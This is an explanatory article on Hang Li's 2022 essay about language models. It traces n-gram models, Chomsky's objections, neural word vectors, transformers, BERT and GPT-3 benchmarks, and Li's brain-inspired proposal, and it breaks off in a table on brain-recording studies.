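# Hang Li's essay "Language Models: Past, Present, and Future" (Communications of the ACM, 2022)

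## The essay, its author, and language modeling before transformers

*Language Models: Past, Present, and Future* is an overview article by the computer scientist Hang Li (李航). Language models assign probabilities to sequences of words, or to the next word given the words before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. The article appeared in July 2022 in *Communications of the ACM* (volume 65, number 7, pages 56–63), the monthly magazine that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) sends to its members in every branch of computing. The line under the title lists "basic concepts, intuitive explanations, technical achievements, and fundamental challenges".

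Although the article is dated 2022, Li said in an interview with ACM (2023) that it was written in 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Li saw ChatGPT's success as further evidence of "the great potential of language modeling for AI", but said the limitations described in the article were still evident. To overcome them, Li suggested seeking inspiration from the human brain.

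Li has worked mostly in company laboratories. According to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), Li worked at NEC's central research laboratory in Japan from 1990 to 2001, at Microsoft Research Asia until 2012, and then at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab as chief scientist and director until 2017. Li then joined ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as director of its AI Lab and later head of research, and is now chief scientist and distinguished visiting professor at AIR. Students in China may know Li from the textbook *Machine Learning Methods*, which has sold more than 360,000 copies.

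### Markov's letters and Shannon's n-grams

The history starts with the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov, who in 1913 wanted a real example of random events that depend on one another and took it from poetry. According to *LLMs Unplugged* (2026), his interest was purely mathematical. He went through 20,000 letters of Alexander Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin* by hand and sorted them into vowels and consonants. About 43 percent were vowels. Markov found that the chance of a vowel depended heavily on the letter before it. The chance was 13 percent after a vowel and 66 percent after a consonant, whereas it would have been about 43 percent after either if each letter were independent of the one before.

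Markov had already worked out the theory of such sequences, which *Social Evolution of Published Text and The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates to 1906. In a Markov chain, the probability of the next item depends only on the current one. Applying that to whole sentences takes one more piece of mathematics, the chain rule of probability. For a sentence of $T$ words,

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

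The probability of a sentence is the probability of its first word, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. This rule is exact and requires no assumptions about language. It also explains why the two halves of the definition of a language model are equivalent, since multiplying the probabilities of each next word gives the probability of the sentence.

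The trouble is the long histories on the right-hand side. Few stretches of ten words ever occur twice, so nobody can estimate what follows them by counting. An n-gram model gets round this by keeping only the last $n-1$ words and forgetting the rest:

$$P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\approx P(w_t\mid w_{t-n+1},\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

Lecture slides from Shandong University describe this as sorting histories into classes, where two histories belong to the same class if their last $n-1$ words match. A bigram model ($n=2$) uses one previous word, a trigram model ($n=3$) uses two, and a unigram model uses none.

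Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, built models like these in 1948. He proposed English text as a new application of Markov chains, and *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) notes that he didn't realize Markov had already applied them to text. Unlike Markov, Shannon used the models to generate text. He started with letters drawn at random, then drew them according to their frequency in English, then according to the letter before, and then the two letters before. He did the same with words. For some of these samples he used a book instead of frequency tables. He opened it at random and picked a letter, opened it at another page and read until that letter appeared, wrote down the letter after it, and repeated the process with the new letter. This draws from the right conditional probabilities because the book supplies the frequencies.

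The text gets steadily more like English as the context grows. Shannon's word-level bigram sample begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer", which is nonsense as a whole, though any four or five consecutive words could pass for ordinary English. He stopped there because "the labor involved becomes enormous at the next stage".

### Measuring how badly a model predicts

Judging samples by eye does not get far, and information theory supplied something better. Give the model a text that it has not seen, go through it word by word, and note the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came. The cross-entropy is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is 2 raised to that average:

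$$H=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 P(w_t\mid \text{the words before } w_t),\qquad \text{perplexity}=2^{H}.$$

Cross-entropy is measured in bits per word. A word to which the model gave probability 1/2 adds one bit to the total, a word at 1/8 adds three, and a word at 1 adds none. Perplexity converts the bits per word into a number of choices. A model with a perplexity of 100 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. Frederick Jelinek and colleagues at IBM introduced perplexity for speech recognition in 1977. Two perplexities are comparable only if both models predicted the same text, divided into the same units.

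Shannon had already measured English in bits by then. His 1951 paper on printed English gave 4.70 bits per letter if all 26 letters are equally likely, 4.14 if the letter frequencies are known, 3.56 if the previous letter is known, and about 3.3 if the previous two are known. These correspond to perplexities of 26, 18, 12 and 10. Shannon then asked people to guess the next letter of a passage and, from the number of guesses they needed with 100 letters of context, estimated the true figure at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. The letter tables therefore missed most of what a reader of English knows, and language modeling since then can fairly be described as an attempt to close that gap.

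### A bigram model worked by hand

Suppose a corpus has three sentences: "the cat sat", "the cat ran" and "the dog sat". Each sentence needs a start marker, so that its first word has something to depend on, and an end marker. Notre Dame's *Language Models*, a set of course notes, explains the end marker by describing sentences made by rolling a die with a word on each face, where at least one face must mean "stop". Without that face, the probabilities of sentences of all lengths would not sum to one.

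To train the model, count what follows each word and divide by the total.

| Previous word | What follows it in the corpus | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| start marker | the (3 times) | the 1 |
| the | cat (2), dog (1) | cat 2/3, dog 1/3 |
| cat | sat (1), ran (1) | sat 1/2, ran 1/2 |
| dog | sat (1) | sat 1 |
| sat | end marker (2) | end 1 |
| ran | end marker (1) | end 1 |

The sentence "the cat sat" involves four predictions, because the end marker counts as one. Its probability is

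$$1\times\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1=\tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The cross-entropy is $\log_2 3$ divided by 4, or about 0.40 bits, and the perplexity is $3^{1/4}$, or about 1.32. This perplexity is very low, but the sentence comes from the model's training data and the vocabulary has only five words.

The words "dog" and "ran" both appear in the training sentences, but "ran" never directly follows "dog". The model therefore gives "the dog ran" a probability of $1\times\frac{1}{3}\times 0\times 1 = 0$, which makes the perplexity infinite. Each of the three training sentences gets probability 1/3, so every other sentence gets zero.

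This is the problem of sparse data. A trigram model over a vocabulary of 10,000 words has $10{,}000^3=10^{12}$ probabilities to estimate, one for every possible run of three words. A corpus of a billion words contains at most a billion different runs, so at least 999 in every 1,000 estimates stay at zero, including those for many valid phrases. The Shandong slides do the same calculation for a vocabulary of 5,000 words and get 125 billion probabilities. Lengthening the context improved Shannon's samples, but each extra word multiplies the number of probabilities by the size of the vocabulary.

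The standard fix is smoothing, which moves a little probability from word sequences in the corpus to sequences missing from it. The crudest version adds one to every count. Six things can come next in the toy corpus (five words and the end marker), so the probability of "ran" after "dog" becomes $(0+1)/(1+6)=1/7$, and "the dog ran" gets a probability of about 1/248 instead of zero. However, the probability of "the cat sat" falls from 1/3 to 1/72. Researchers found much better ways to share out the probability. Adding one also makes "the" as likely as "ran" after "dog", because the counts contain no information about which words are similar, such as that "dog" is more like "cat" than like a verb.

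### Chomsky's objection and the statistical reply

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought Shannon's approach of measuring frequencies was misguided. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), he held that people produce and understand an unlimited number of sentences by applying unconscious rules to hierarchical structures. In papers and a book published in 1956 and 1957, he argued that no finite-state model can do this. A finite-state model has a fixed number of internal states and moves from one to another as it goes through the words. An n-gram model is a special case whose state is the last $n-1$ words.

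The argument relies on nested dependencies. In English, "if" calls for "then" and "either" calls for "or", and a speaker can put one pair inside the other, as in "If either the cat sat or the dog ran, then the house was quiet." The inner pair has to close before the outer one. Suppose a sentence opens $m$ such pairs before closing any. With two kinds of opening word, there are $2^m$ possible sequences of openings, and each requires a different sequence of closings. If the device is in the same state after two different sequences of openings, it must treat what follows in the same way, so it will accept a wrong ending or reject a right one. It therefore needs at least $2^m$ states, or 1,024 for ten levels. Grammar puts no limit on $m$, so no finite number of states is enough.

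An obvious objection is that nobody talks like that. Listeners get lost after two or three levels of nesting, and a finite device with enough states could handle every sentence that anyone has ever said. Chomsky replied that the limit comes from human memory, not the grammar, just as a person who knows how to multiply still cannot multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their head. A finite approximation is good enough for an engineer who wants to predict the next word, but not for Chomsky's goal, a theory of what speakers know.

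Actual n-gram models fail well before ten levels of embedding. In "the dogs that chased the cat were tired", the verb has to agree with "dogs", five words back. A bigram model conditions only on "cat", so it will give "was" a higher probability than "were". George Miller and Chomsky also argued in 1963 that a model with a billion parameters cannot describe what a child learns, because childhood lasts only about a hundred million seconds.

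Chomsky's other argument used two word strings, "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order. Any English speaker can tell that the first is grammatical and the second is not. Presumably neither had ever occurred in English, so Chomsky reasoned that every statistical model would have to reject both on the same grounds. That is true of the raw counts in the table above, which are zero for anything unseen.

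Chomsky's argument prevailed in linguistics. *Inaccessible Neural Language Models Could Reinvigorate Linguistic Nativism* (2023) says that it held back probabilistic work there for over a decade, until engineers revived n-grams in the 1970s for a practical purpose, speech recognition. 洪青阳 (Hong Qingyang), in *语言模型*, a set of Xiamen University lecture slides on language models, gives the formula for finding the words $W$ behind a sound recording $O$: choose the $W$ that makes $P(W)\,P(O\mid W)$ largest. Here $P(W)$ is the language model, which decides between phrases that sound alike, and $P(O\mid W)$ measures how well the words fit the sound.

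The computer scientist Fernando Pereira published the first direct reply to the "colorless" example in 2000. His model predicted the next word from the previous one through one of 16 hidden classes, with all the probabilities learned from newspaper text. Words used in similar ways end up sharing classes, so the model can estimate the probability of a word pair that wasn't in its training text from similar pairs that were. *Social Evolution of Published Text* reports that under Pereira's model the grammatical sentence was about 200,000 times more probable than its reversal.

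This refutes the claim about "any statistical model". It doesn't answer the nesting argument, since Pereira's model still looked back only one word. High probability is also not the same as grammaticality, because a long, correct sentence about an obscure subject can easily be less probable than a short, garbled one. The nesting argument came up again only when models stopped being Markov chains over a few words. Yuan (2025), in *How versus Why*, concludes that ChatGPT and similar systems do capture long-distance dependencies that a Markov process misses. Piantadosi (2024) reaches the conclusion stated in the title of *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, which linguists still debate.

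### Bengio's word vectors

Pereira's 16 classes represented similarities between words only coarsely. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal represented them much more finely in their 2003 paper, *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*. Their neural language model represents words as vectors (lists of numbers) and computes the probabilities with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues introduced it as an answer to sparse data, and Gundersen (2025) presents it the same way in *A History of Large Language Models*.

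The model predicts a word from the $n-1$ words before it, as an n-gram model does, but it does not look anything up in a table of counts. It works in these steps:

1. Every word in the vocabulary has its own vector, typically of 30 to 100 numbers. These start out random.
2. The model takes the vectors of the previous $n-1$ words and joins them end to end into one long vector $x$.
3. A neural network turns $x$ into a score for every word in the vocabulary: $y=b+Wx+U\tanh(d+Ax)$, where $b$, $W$, $U$, $d$ and $A$ hold adjustable numbers.
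4. An exponential function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one: $P(w_t=i)=e^{y_i}/\sum_j e^{y_j}$.

At each word in the corpus, training slightly changes all the adjustable numbers, including the word vectors, to make the right word more probable. In a large corpus, "cat" and "dog" appear in similar contexts, after "the" and before "sat", "slept" or "ate". The network has to produce similar predictions after both, and the simplest way to do that is to give them similar vectors. Three sentences would not be enough to force this, because the pressure comes from having many contexts and few numbers per word. Since a small change in $x$ makes only a small change in the scores, whatever the model then learns about "cat" carries over to "dog". Seeing "the cat ran" raises the probability of "the dog ran", even if the second phrase never occurs in the corpus. Bengio and colleagues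 gave the example that a model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should also find "A dog was running in a room" likely, although the two sentences share almost no words.

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, two words of context, 60 numbers per word and 50 units in the hidden layer, the model has about 2.3 million adjustable numbers, compared with a trillion in the trigram table. Each additional word of context adds a fixed amount to that total, rather than multiplying it by 10,000 as it would in the table.

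Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on two corpora. On the Brown corpus, about a million words of varied American English, their best result was a perplexity of 252, against 312 for the best n-gram model they tried. This is a 19 percent reduction, which the paper reports as a 24 percent difference because it uses the lower figure as the base. On a larger corpus of Associated Press news, with some 14 million words for training, the perplexities were 109 and 117. Both of the network's results came from averaging its predictions with those of a trigram model, so word counts still contributed to them. The smaller gain on the larger corpus fits the explanation from sparse data, because n-gram models improve with more text, but limited training may also have reduced the gain. They trained the news model for only five passes through its data, which took three weeks on 40 processors because the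 network had to compute a score for every word in the vocabulary at every step.

In *Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models*, Sun and Iyyer (2021) found that this design reached a lower perplexity than a baseline transformer, the kind of network behind today's models, when both had only a short stretch of text to go on. It performed poorly with long contexts. They then replaced the transformer's first attention layer with the older design's joined-up word vectors and got small but consistent improvements on three datasets.

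The main limit of Bengio's model was its fixed window. The model could represent "dogs" and "cats" as similar words, but it still used only the last few words to predict the next one, so "the dogs that chased the cat" would have given it the same trouble as any n-gram model. Recurrent networks, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues applied to language modeling with great success in 2010, removed the fixed window. They update a single vector after every word, so in principle the start of a sentence can still affect predictions at its end. In practice, that vector must hold information about all the preceding words, and information about distant words tends to fade.

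## Pretrained transformers and the essay's claims for them, 2018 to 2022

Besides having fading memory, recurrent networks must process words one at a time, so extra processors do little to speed up training on a long text. The transformer, a network design from 2017, avoided both problems, and large transformers dominated the field by the time Li wrote. Li presents them as the core technology of language processing and attributes their success to a strong architecture, plentiful unlabeled text and cheaper large-scale training. He claims that Google's BERT beat humans at tasks such as reading comprehension after researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further on examples of the task), and that OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote with astonishing fluency.

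### Attention

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for translation. Its main component, attention, lets each position in a text use information directly from other positions.

Take the sentence that defeated the bigram model, "the dogs that chased the cat were tired". To predict "were" after "cat", the network has to draw on "dogs", four places back. Each position has a vector, as in Bengio's model. The network multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get three new ones: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the information that a position needs, the key represents the kind of information that it offers, and the value is the information itself. Attention at "cat" then works like this:

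1. Take the dot product of the query at "cat" with the key at each position up to and including "cat" (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results). A large dot product means a good match.
2. Divide each result by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the keys.
3. Turn the results into weights that sum to one, using the same exponential function that turned Bengio's scores into probabilities. Its name is softmax.
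4. Multiply each position's value by its weight and add them up.

With the queries, keys and values for all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole calculation fits on one line:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that each key has four entries, so $\sqrt{d_k}=2$, and that the dot products for "dogs", "chased" and "cat" are 4, 0 and 2, leaving out the other words. Dividing by 2 gives 2, 0 and 1, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. Suppose also that one entry in each value vector records grammatical number: 1 for the plural "dogs", −1 for the singular "cat" and 0 for "chased". The weighted sum is 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.42, and this positive result favours "were". Real networks rarely store a fact in a single entry, but the calculation is the same.

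Training suffers without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If the numbers in queries and keys vary independently with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues used $d_k=64$, so typical dot products differ by around 8. Softmax would turn a gap of 8 into a weight ratio of about 3,000 to 1. One position would take nearly all the weight, and small adjustments to the network would change almost nothing, leaving little signal for training. Dividing by 8 reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio to about 2.7 to 1.

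A single weighted average also mixes different kinds of information, so the transformer runs several attention calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices. One can track the subject of the verb while another tracks something else. Vaswani and colleagues used eight of these "heads". They also added a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark its position, because the order of the terms doesn't affect a weighted sum.

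In a transformer, information from a word 100 places back arrives in one step instead of passing through 100 updates, as it would in a recurrent network. But the transformer has to compare every position with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the comparisons. For sentences, attention still takes less computation than recurrence. By Vaswani and colleagues' operation counts, a layer of attention over 50 words with 512 numbers per word needs about a tenth of the work of a recurrent layer, and processors can do it for all the words at once.

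In English-to-German translation, the larger transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier system scored 26.36 and used more than three times as much computation. A smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about one twenty-third of the earlier system's computation, after training for 12 hours on eight graphics processors. Two of Li's three reasons are hard to separate because much of the architecture's strength came from needing less computation to train.

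### Predicting the next word and filling in blanks

OpenAI's GPT models (short for "generative pre-trained transformer") predict each word from the words to its left. This is the chain rule again, with a transformer computing the probabilities. During training, the network sets the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so their attention weights become zero. One pass over a 1,000-word text then yields about 1,000 predictions, each based only on the words before it.

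BERT works differently. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, argued that left-to-right prediction wastes half of the context. In "the ___ barked all night", the words before the gap allow almost any noun, and the words after it leave few besides "dog". But if every position can draw on both sides, a word can indirectly reach its own prediction, and the task becomes trivial. Their solution was to hide some of the words and train the network to restore them. The two objectives, both of which training tries to make as small as possible, are

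$$L_{\text{GPT}}=-\sum_{t}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),\qquad L_{\text{BERT}}=-\sum_{t\in M}\log P(w_t\mid \tilde{w}),$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $\tilde{w}$ is the text with those words hidden.

Both models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. BERT's training procedure picks about 150 of every 1,000 tokens at random. It replaces about 120 of these with a blank marker and 15 with random tokens, and leaves the other 15 unchanged. It doesn't use the marker for all 150 because the marker never appears in real tasks, where a network trained to make predictions only at blanks would be of little use. Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT to tell whether one passage really followed another. They reported that this helped a good deal, but Yinhan Liu and colleagues found in their 2019 RoBERTa paper that BERT-style models did as well without it.

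Devlin and colleagues tested the case for using context from both sides by changing only the direction, and the results supported it. A left-to-right version trained on the same text scored 77.8 on SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, while the fill-in-the-blank version scored 87.9. Both were trained without the passage task. But BERT cannot generate text the way a writer does, one word after another, because it relies on words to the right that have not been written yet. Its predictions also do not multiply into the probability of a sentence, so it is not strictly a language model in the sense of the chain rule. *Natural language processing with transformers*, a review article, accordingly recommends BERT for search and classification and GPT for generating text.

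| Model | Year | Parameters (adjustable numbers) | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2018 | 117 million | about 7,000 unpublished books |
| BERT, larger version | 2018 | 340 million | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | about 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web |

GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many parameters as the first GPT, released two years earlier. Its training took about $3\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, more than 10,000 times as many as the larger translation model of 2017. Although each operation had become cheaper, the total cost of training rose steeply, and few organizations could afford it.

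### Why pretraining saved on labels

Before pretraining became common, a developer who wanted a program to sort film reviews into positive and negative usually had to collect thousands of reviews, pay people to label them, and train a network largely from scratch. The developer could give the network ready-made word vectors, but it still had to learn from the labeled reviews how words combine, including that "not" reverses the meaning of what follows.

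In pretraining, a network learns most of what it needs for a task from unlabeled text. The next or missing word serves as the label, so nobody has to label the text by hand. To restore the missing word in "the film was so dull that I ___ asleep", a network has to learn some grammar, some idiom and something about how dull films affect people. Fine-tuning then only has to connect that knowledge to the task. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Processing via Large Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021), a survey from the year Li was writing, describes the method as general pretraining on a large unlabeled corpus followed by a small amount of training for each task.

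Fine-tuning the larger BERT for a task with three possible answers adds 3,072 parameters to its 340 million. Fine-tuning adjusts all of them, but the original 340 million start from useful values. Devlin and colleagues reported that anyone with the pretrained model could repeat each of their results in at most an hour on one of Google's specialized processors.

The benefit was largest on tasks with few labeled examples. In one task, with only 2,500 training examples, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The larger BERT got 70.1 percent right, against 61.7 percent for the best system before GPT. In another, with 8,500 examples, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, as Chomsky did with "colorless green ideas". BERT scored 60.5, up from 35.0, on a scale where guessing earns 0. With 67,000 labeled film-review sentences, the improvement was only 1.7 points.

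Pretraining did not guarantee better results. On the task with 2,500 examples, the first GPT scored 56.0 percent, below the older systems and not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### BERT and the human score

The claim that BERT beat humans at reading comprehension rests on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues built it in 2016 from Wikipedia passages and about 100,000 questions that paid online workers wrote about them. Each answer is a stretch of the passage, so the system only has to mark where it starts and ends. BERT scored 93.2 on the test, compared with 91.2 for humans.

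These are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues got the human score by having additional workers answer the same questions, at a recommended speed of five questions in two minutes. They treated one worker's answer as the attempt and the others as the references. Most mismatches were over how much to include in an answer. For example, one worker marked "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". The scoring ignores "the", so the shorter answer contains two of the longer one's four words. That gives an F1 of 67, even though both workers had understood the passage.

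The human score therefore measures how well hurried workers agree on where an answer starts and ends, not the best that people can do at reading. BERT could learn where these workers tend to start and end an answer from tens of thousands of training examples, while the workers had only brief instructions. The winning entry also combined several BERT models and had extra training on a second set of questions. A single model with that extra training scored 91.8, almost the same as the workers.

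On SQuAD 2.0, a harder version that includes questions the passage doesn't answer, BERT scored 83.1 and humans 89.5. Systems built on BERT passed that human score in 2019, so the claim was true of both versions of the test by the time Li wrote. However, a higher score on these tests doesn't necessarily mean better reading comprehension in general.

Robin Jia and Percy Liang had already given a reason for doubt in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017). They added one sentence to the end of SQuAD passages that resembled the question but did not answer it. One question was about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the passage is John Elway. Their procedure changed the names and numbers in the question, made up an answer and turned the result into a statement: "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The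 system they tested switched its answer to Jeff Dean.

Across 16 published systems, the average F1 score fell from 75 to 36. Human scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but this version of the test counted the worst result over several added sentences, so ordinary mistakes also lowered the score. With a single added sentence chosen at random, human scores fell by only 3.4 points. The systems had evidently been matching words in the question to nearby words in the passage. This works well on the original test because the passage seldom contains a second sentence that looks like the question.

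All 16 systems predate BERT, so the experiment shows that a high SQuAD score could come from shortcuts but doesn't show that BERT's did. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao tested BERT itself in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), on a task where the system must choose which of two statements makes an argument work. BERT reached 77 percent, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found that certain words, especially "not", appeared more often in the right statements than in the wrong ones. When they added reworked copies of the arguments so that these words no longer indicated the right answer, BERT's score fell to chance. The task differs from SQuAD, but the result makes it hard to take a human-level score from those years as proof of human-level comprehension.

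### GPT-3 and its readers

The essay rightly puts "fine-tuned" in quotation marks when describing GPT-3, because the model can be given a task by a different method. The title of OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), refers to this method. The user writes a few solved examples into the prompt, such as three English words with their French translations, and then adds a fourth English word alone. The most likely continuation is that word's French translation. The model's parameters don't change, so it retains nothing from the examples afterward. Fine-tuning, by contrast, permanently changes the parameters and produces a separate model for each task.

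Prompting required even fewer labeled examples than fine-tuning, but it was less accurate. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored 69.8 on SQuAD 2.0, well below fine-tuned BERT, which was two years older and had about a five-hundredth of the parameters.

GPT-3's news articles, however, were hard to tell from those written by people. OpenAI's researchers took 25 articles from the news site Newser and gave GPT-3 each headline and subheading, along with three other news articles as examples. GPT-3 wrote five versions of each article, and a program picked the one closest in length to the original so that nobody could choose the best. The researchers recruited 80 people to judge whether a person or a machine had written each article, and excluded nine of them from the results. The rest were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For articles by the smallest model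 in the series, which had 125 million parameters, people were right 76 percent of the time, and accuracy mostly fell as the models grew.

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) extended the result beyond news. Untrained readers could not tell GPT-3's text from human text in news, stories, or recipes. The researchers then tried three ways of training readers. The best raised accuracy to 55 percent, and none significantly improved it across all three kinds of text. So Li's claim about fluency was right, and if anything cautious.

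These experiments also show that fluency is weak evidence of knowledge or reasoning. The readers in the second study mostly went by surface qualities such as style and grammar, which are what a next-word predictor learns best. GPT-3 had no access to the events behind the headlines and had to make up the details, but a reader who doesn't check facts can't tell. *Dissociating language and thought* (2023) calls inferring knowledge and reasoning from long, coherent text the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy. GPT-3's arithmetic is an example of the gap between fluency and reasoning, because its wrong answers were as well formed as its right ones. With examples in the prompt, it added two-digit numbers perfectly, but it got 80 percent of three-digit sums right and only 9 percent of five-digit sums.

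Li also thought that fluency was not enough. In the interview with ACM, Li said that controllable generation, making a model produce the content or form that someone asks for, was still an unsolved problem. Li wanted models to learn from less data and with less computation, too. GPT-3 had both problems. Its training rewarded likely continuations, whether or not they were true or what the user wanted, and a prompt could make the desired text more likely but could not guarantee it. Its training text was some 3,000 times as long as the perhaps 100 million words a child has heard by age twelve.

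## The essay's proposal to learn from the human brain

In the January 2023 interview with ACM, Li explained how inspiration from the brain might make language models both easier to control and more efficient. Li used a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who described computing systems at three levels:

- The function level covers what a system computes and why. (Marr himself called it the computational level.)
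- The algorithm level covers the steps and representations it uses.
- The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

Li looked to the brain for inspiration mainly at the level of function, asking what it does with language without trying to copy its neurons. An abacus and a pocket calculator, for example, compute the same function when they add up a bill, but they use different algorithms and parts.

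Li made two suggestions. The first was to train models on images paired with text, because human language understanding involves vision as well as words. A text-only model learns about dogs from what people write about them, and people rarely write down what every reader can already picture. Li expected a model trained on both to be useful for language and computer vision, and to be more powerful than existing models. Its usefulness in both fields follows fairly directly from the training data, but the claim that it would be more powerful needs evidence that pictures improve a model's handling of language. Li offered none in the interview, though most leading models have since adopted multimodal training. Li's team was already working on the idea, and Li's homepage lists a 2022 paper on aligning texts with visual concepts and a 2023 model for vision and language, X2-VLM.

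Li's second, more unusual suggestion was a new transformer with one module for Broca's area and another for Wernicke's area. Li described Broca's area as the part of the brain responsible for grammar and Wernicke's area as responsible for the lexicon (vocabulary). The Wernicke module would generate the meaning and the Broca module the expression. Li called this "very challenging" but worth exploring.

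### What the split was supposed to achieve

Li expected the new design to solve controllable generation. GPT-3 settles content and wording together, one token at a time, so a user has no separate handle on either. Li gave no equations, but one way to write the alternative is

$$P(w)=\sum_m P(m)\,P(w\mid m),$$

where $w$ is the text and $m$ is its meaning. The Wernicke module supplies $P(m)$ and the Broca module supplies $P(w\mid m)$. To control the content, a user would fix $m$. To turn a text message about a cancelled meeting into a formal letter, the user would keep $m$ and change only how the Broca module words it.

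Training the system would be difficult because it would have to discover $m$ from text that isn't labeled with its meaning. The equation alone doesn't ensure that $m$ carries the meaning, because it also holds if $m$ is empty and the Broca module generates the text by itself, as an ordinary language model does. Training would need some other way to put the meaning there. Users also make their requests in words, so the system would still have to translate each request into the right $m$, and a mistake there would produce a well-written answer to the wrong question.

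The argument for sample efficiency is that language combines sentence patterns with vocabulary, and that learning them separately takes less data. If a language has 1,000 nouns and 100 sentence patterns, each with a gap for one noun, a learner who treats every sentence as a separate fact has 100,000 facts to learn. Learning the patterns and nouns separately reduces that to 1,100, and the learner can use a new noun in all 100 patterns after seeing it once.

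Existing models already get part of this saving through word vectors like Bengio's, so the gain over a transformer would be far smaller than the count suggests. Patterns also depend on particular words. Most English speakers accept "She gave the library a book" but not "She donated the library a book", although the verbs have nearly the same meaning. A learner has to store which verbs fit which patterns, and it isn't obvious which module should do that.

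Li also expected the split to save computation, but did not explain how. Training would be shorter if it needed fewer examples, and a module for grammar alone might be small. But the modules would have to exchange information constantly, which also takes computation.

A further problem with the proposal as a whole is that its efficiency and control arguments divide language differently. The efficiency argument separates patterns from vocabulary, while the control argument separates meaning from expression. Choosing "called off" over "cancelled" is a matter of both vocabulary and expression. A single pair of modules could not follow both divisions.

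### Two areas or one network

The classical account comes from patients with brain damage. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca described a man who could say little more than one syllable and had damage in the left frontal lobe. In 1874 the German neurologist Carl Wernicke described patients who spoke fluently but made little sense and understood poorly. They had damage further back, in the left temporal lobe. Researchers connected Broca's area with grammar much later, partly because patients with Broca's type of speech loss often misunderstand sentences in which only the grammar shows who did what to whom.

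Research partly supports this account. In their review *Linguistics and human brain*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) say that Broca's area broadly contributes to building and repairing sentence structure, while temporal regions activate and combine word meanings. But they link simpler kinds of syntax to the front of the temporal lobe, and describe syntax and meaning as interacting in both frontal and temporal regions. In *The neural architecture of language*, Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) describe a network that extends across the left frontal and temporal lobes, and say that researchers still debate which parts do what. Evelina Fedorenko, a senior researcher on that paper, reported with other colleagues in 2020 that the parts of this network that respond to sentence structure respond at least as strongly to word meanings.

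Evidence from patients also complicates the classical account. J. P. Mohr and colleagues found in 1978 that damage confined to Broca's area usually causes only temporary speech problems, and that lasting Broca's aphasia requires a much larger injury. Li's description is a reasonable summary of the textbook account, but an engineer copying the brain would not start with separate modules for grammar and vocabulary.

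Li could reasonably reply that the proposal is based on the brain's functions, not its anatomy. Web designers keep a page's text separate from its font and layout instructions, which is useful whether or not any brain does the same. A transformer that separated meaning from expression could likewise be easier to control, regardless of where the brain handles each.

With this reply, though, the proposal needs support from experiments, because if the brain doesn't divide language this way, human fluency is no evidence that the division helps. The obvious experiment would train a divided transformer and an ordinary one of the same size on the same text, then compare their perplexity and how well they follow instructions. None of the titles on Li's homepage describes such a divided model. The case for the division also can't rest on grammar alone. *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and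 Love the Language Models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) starts from the observation that language models already produce fluent, grammatical text, and these models have no separate grammar module.

### Comparing models with brain recordings

Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well the internal activity of 43 language models predicts activity in the human language network. The models ranged from simple word vectors to recurrent networks and transformers. The researchers used three existing sets of recordings:

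| What people did | Type of recording | People | Best-performing model's score (GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| read short passages, a sentence at a time | brain scans (fMRI) | 10 | close to 100% |
| read single sentences, a word at a time | electrodes on the brain's surface | 5 | close to 100% |
| listened to five-minute stories | brain scans (fMRI) | 5 | 32% |

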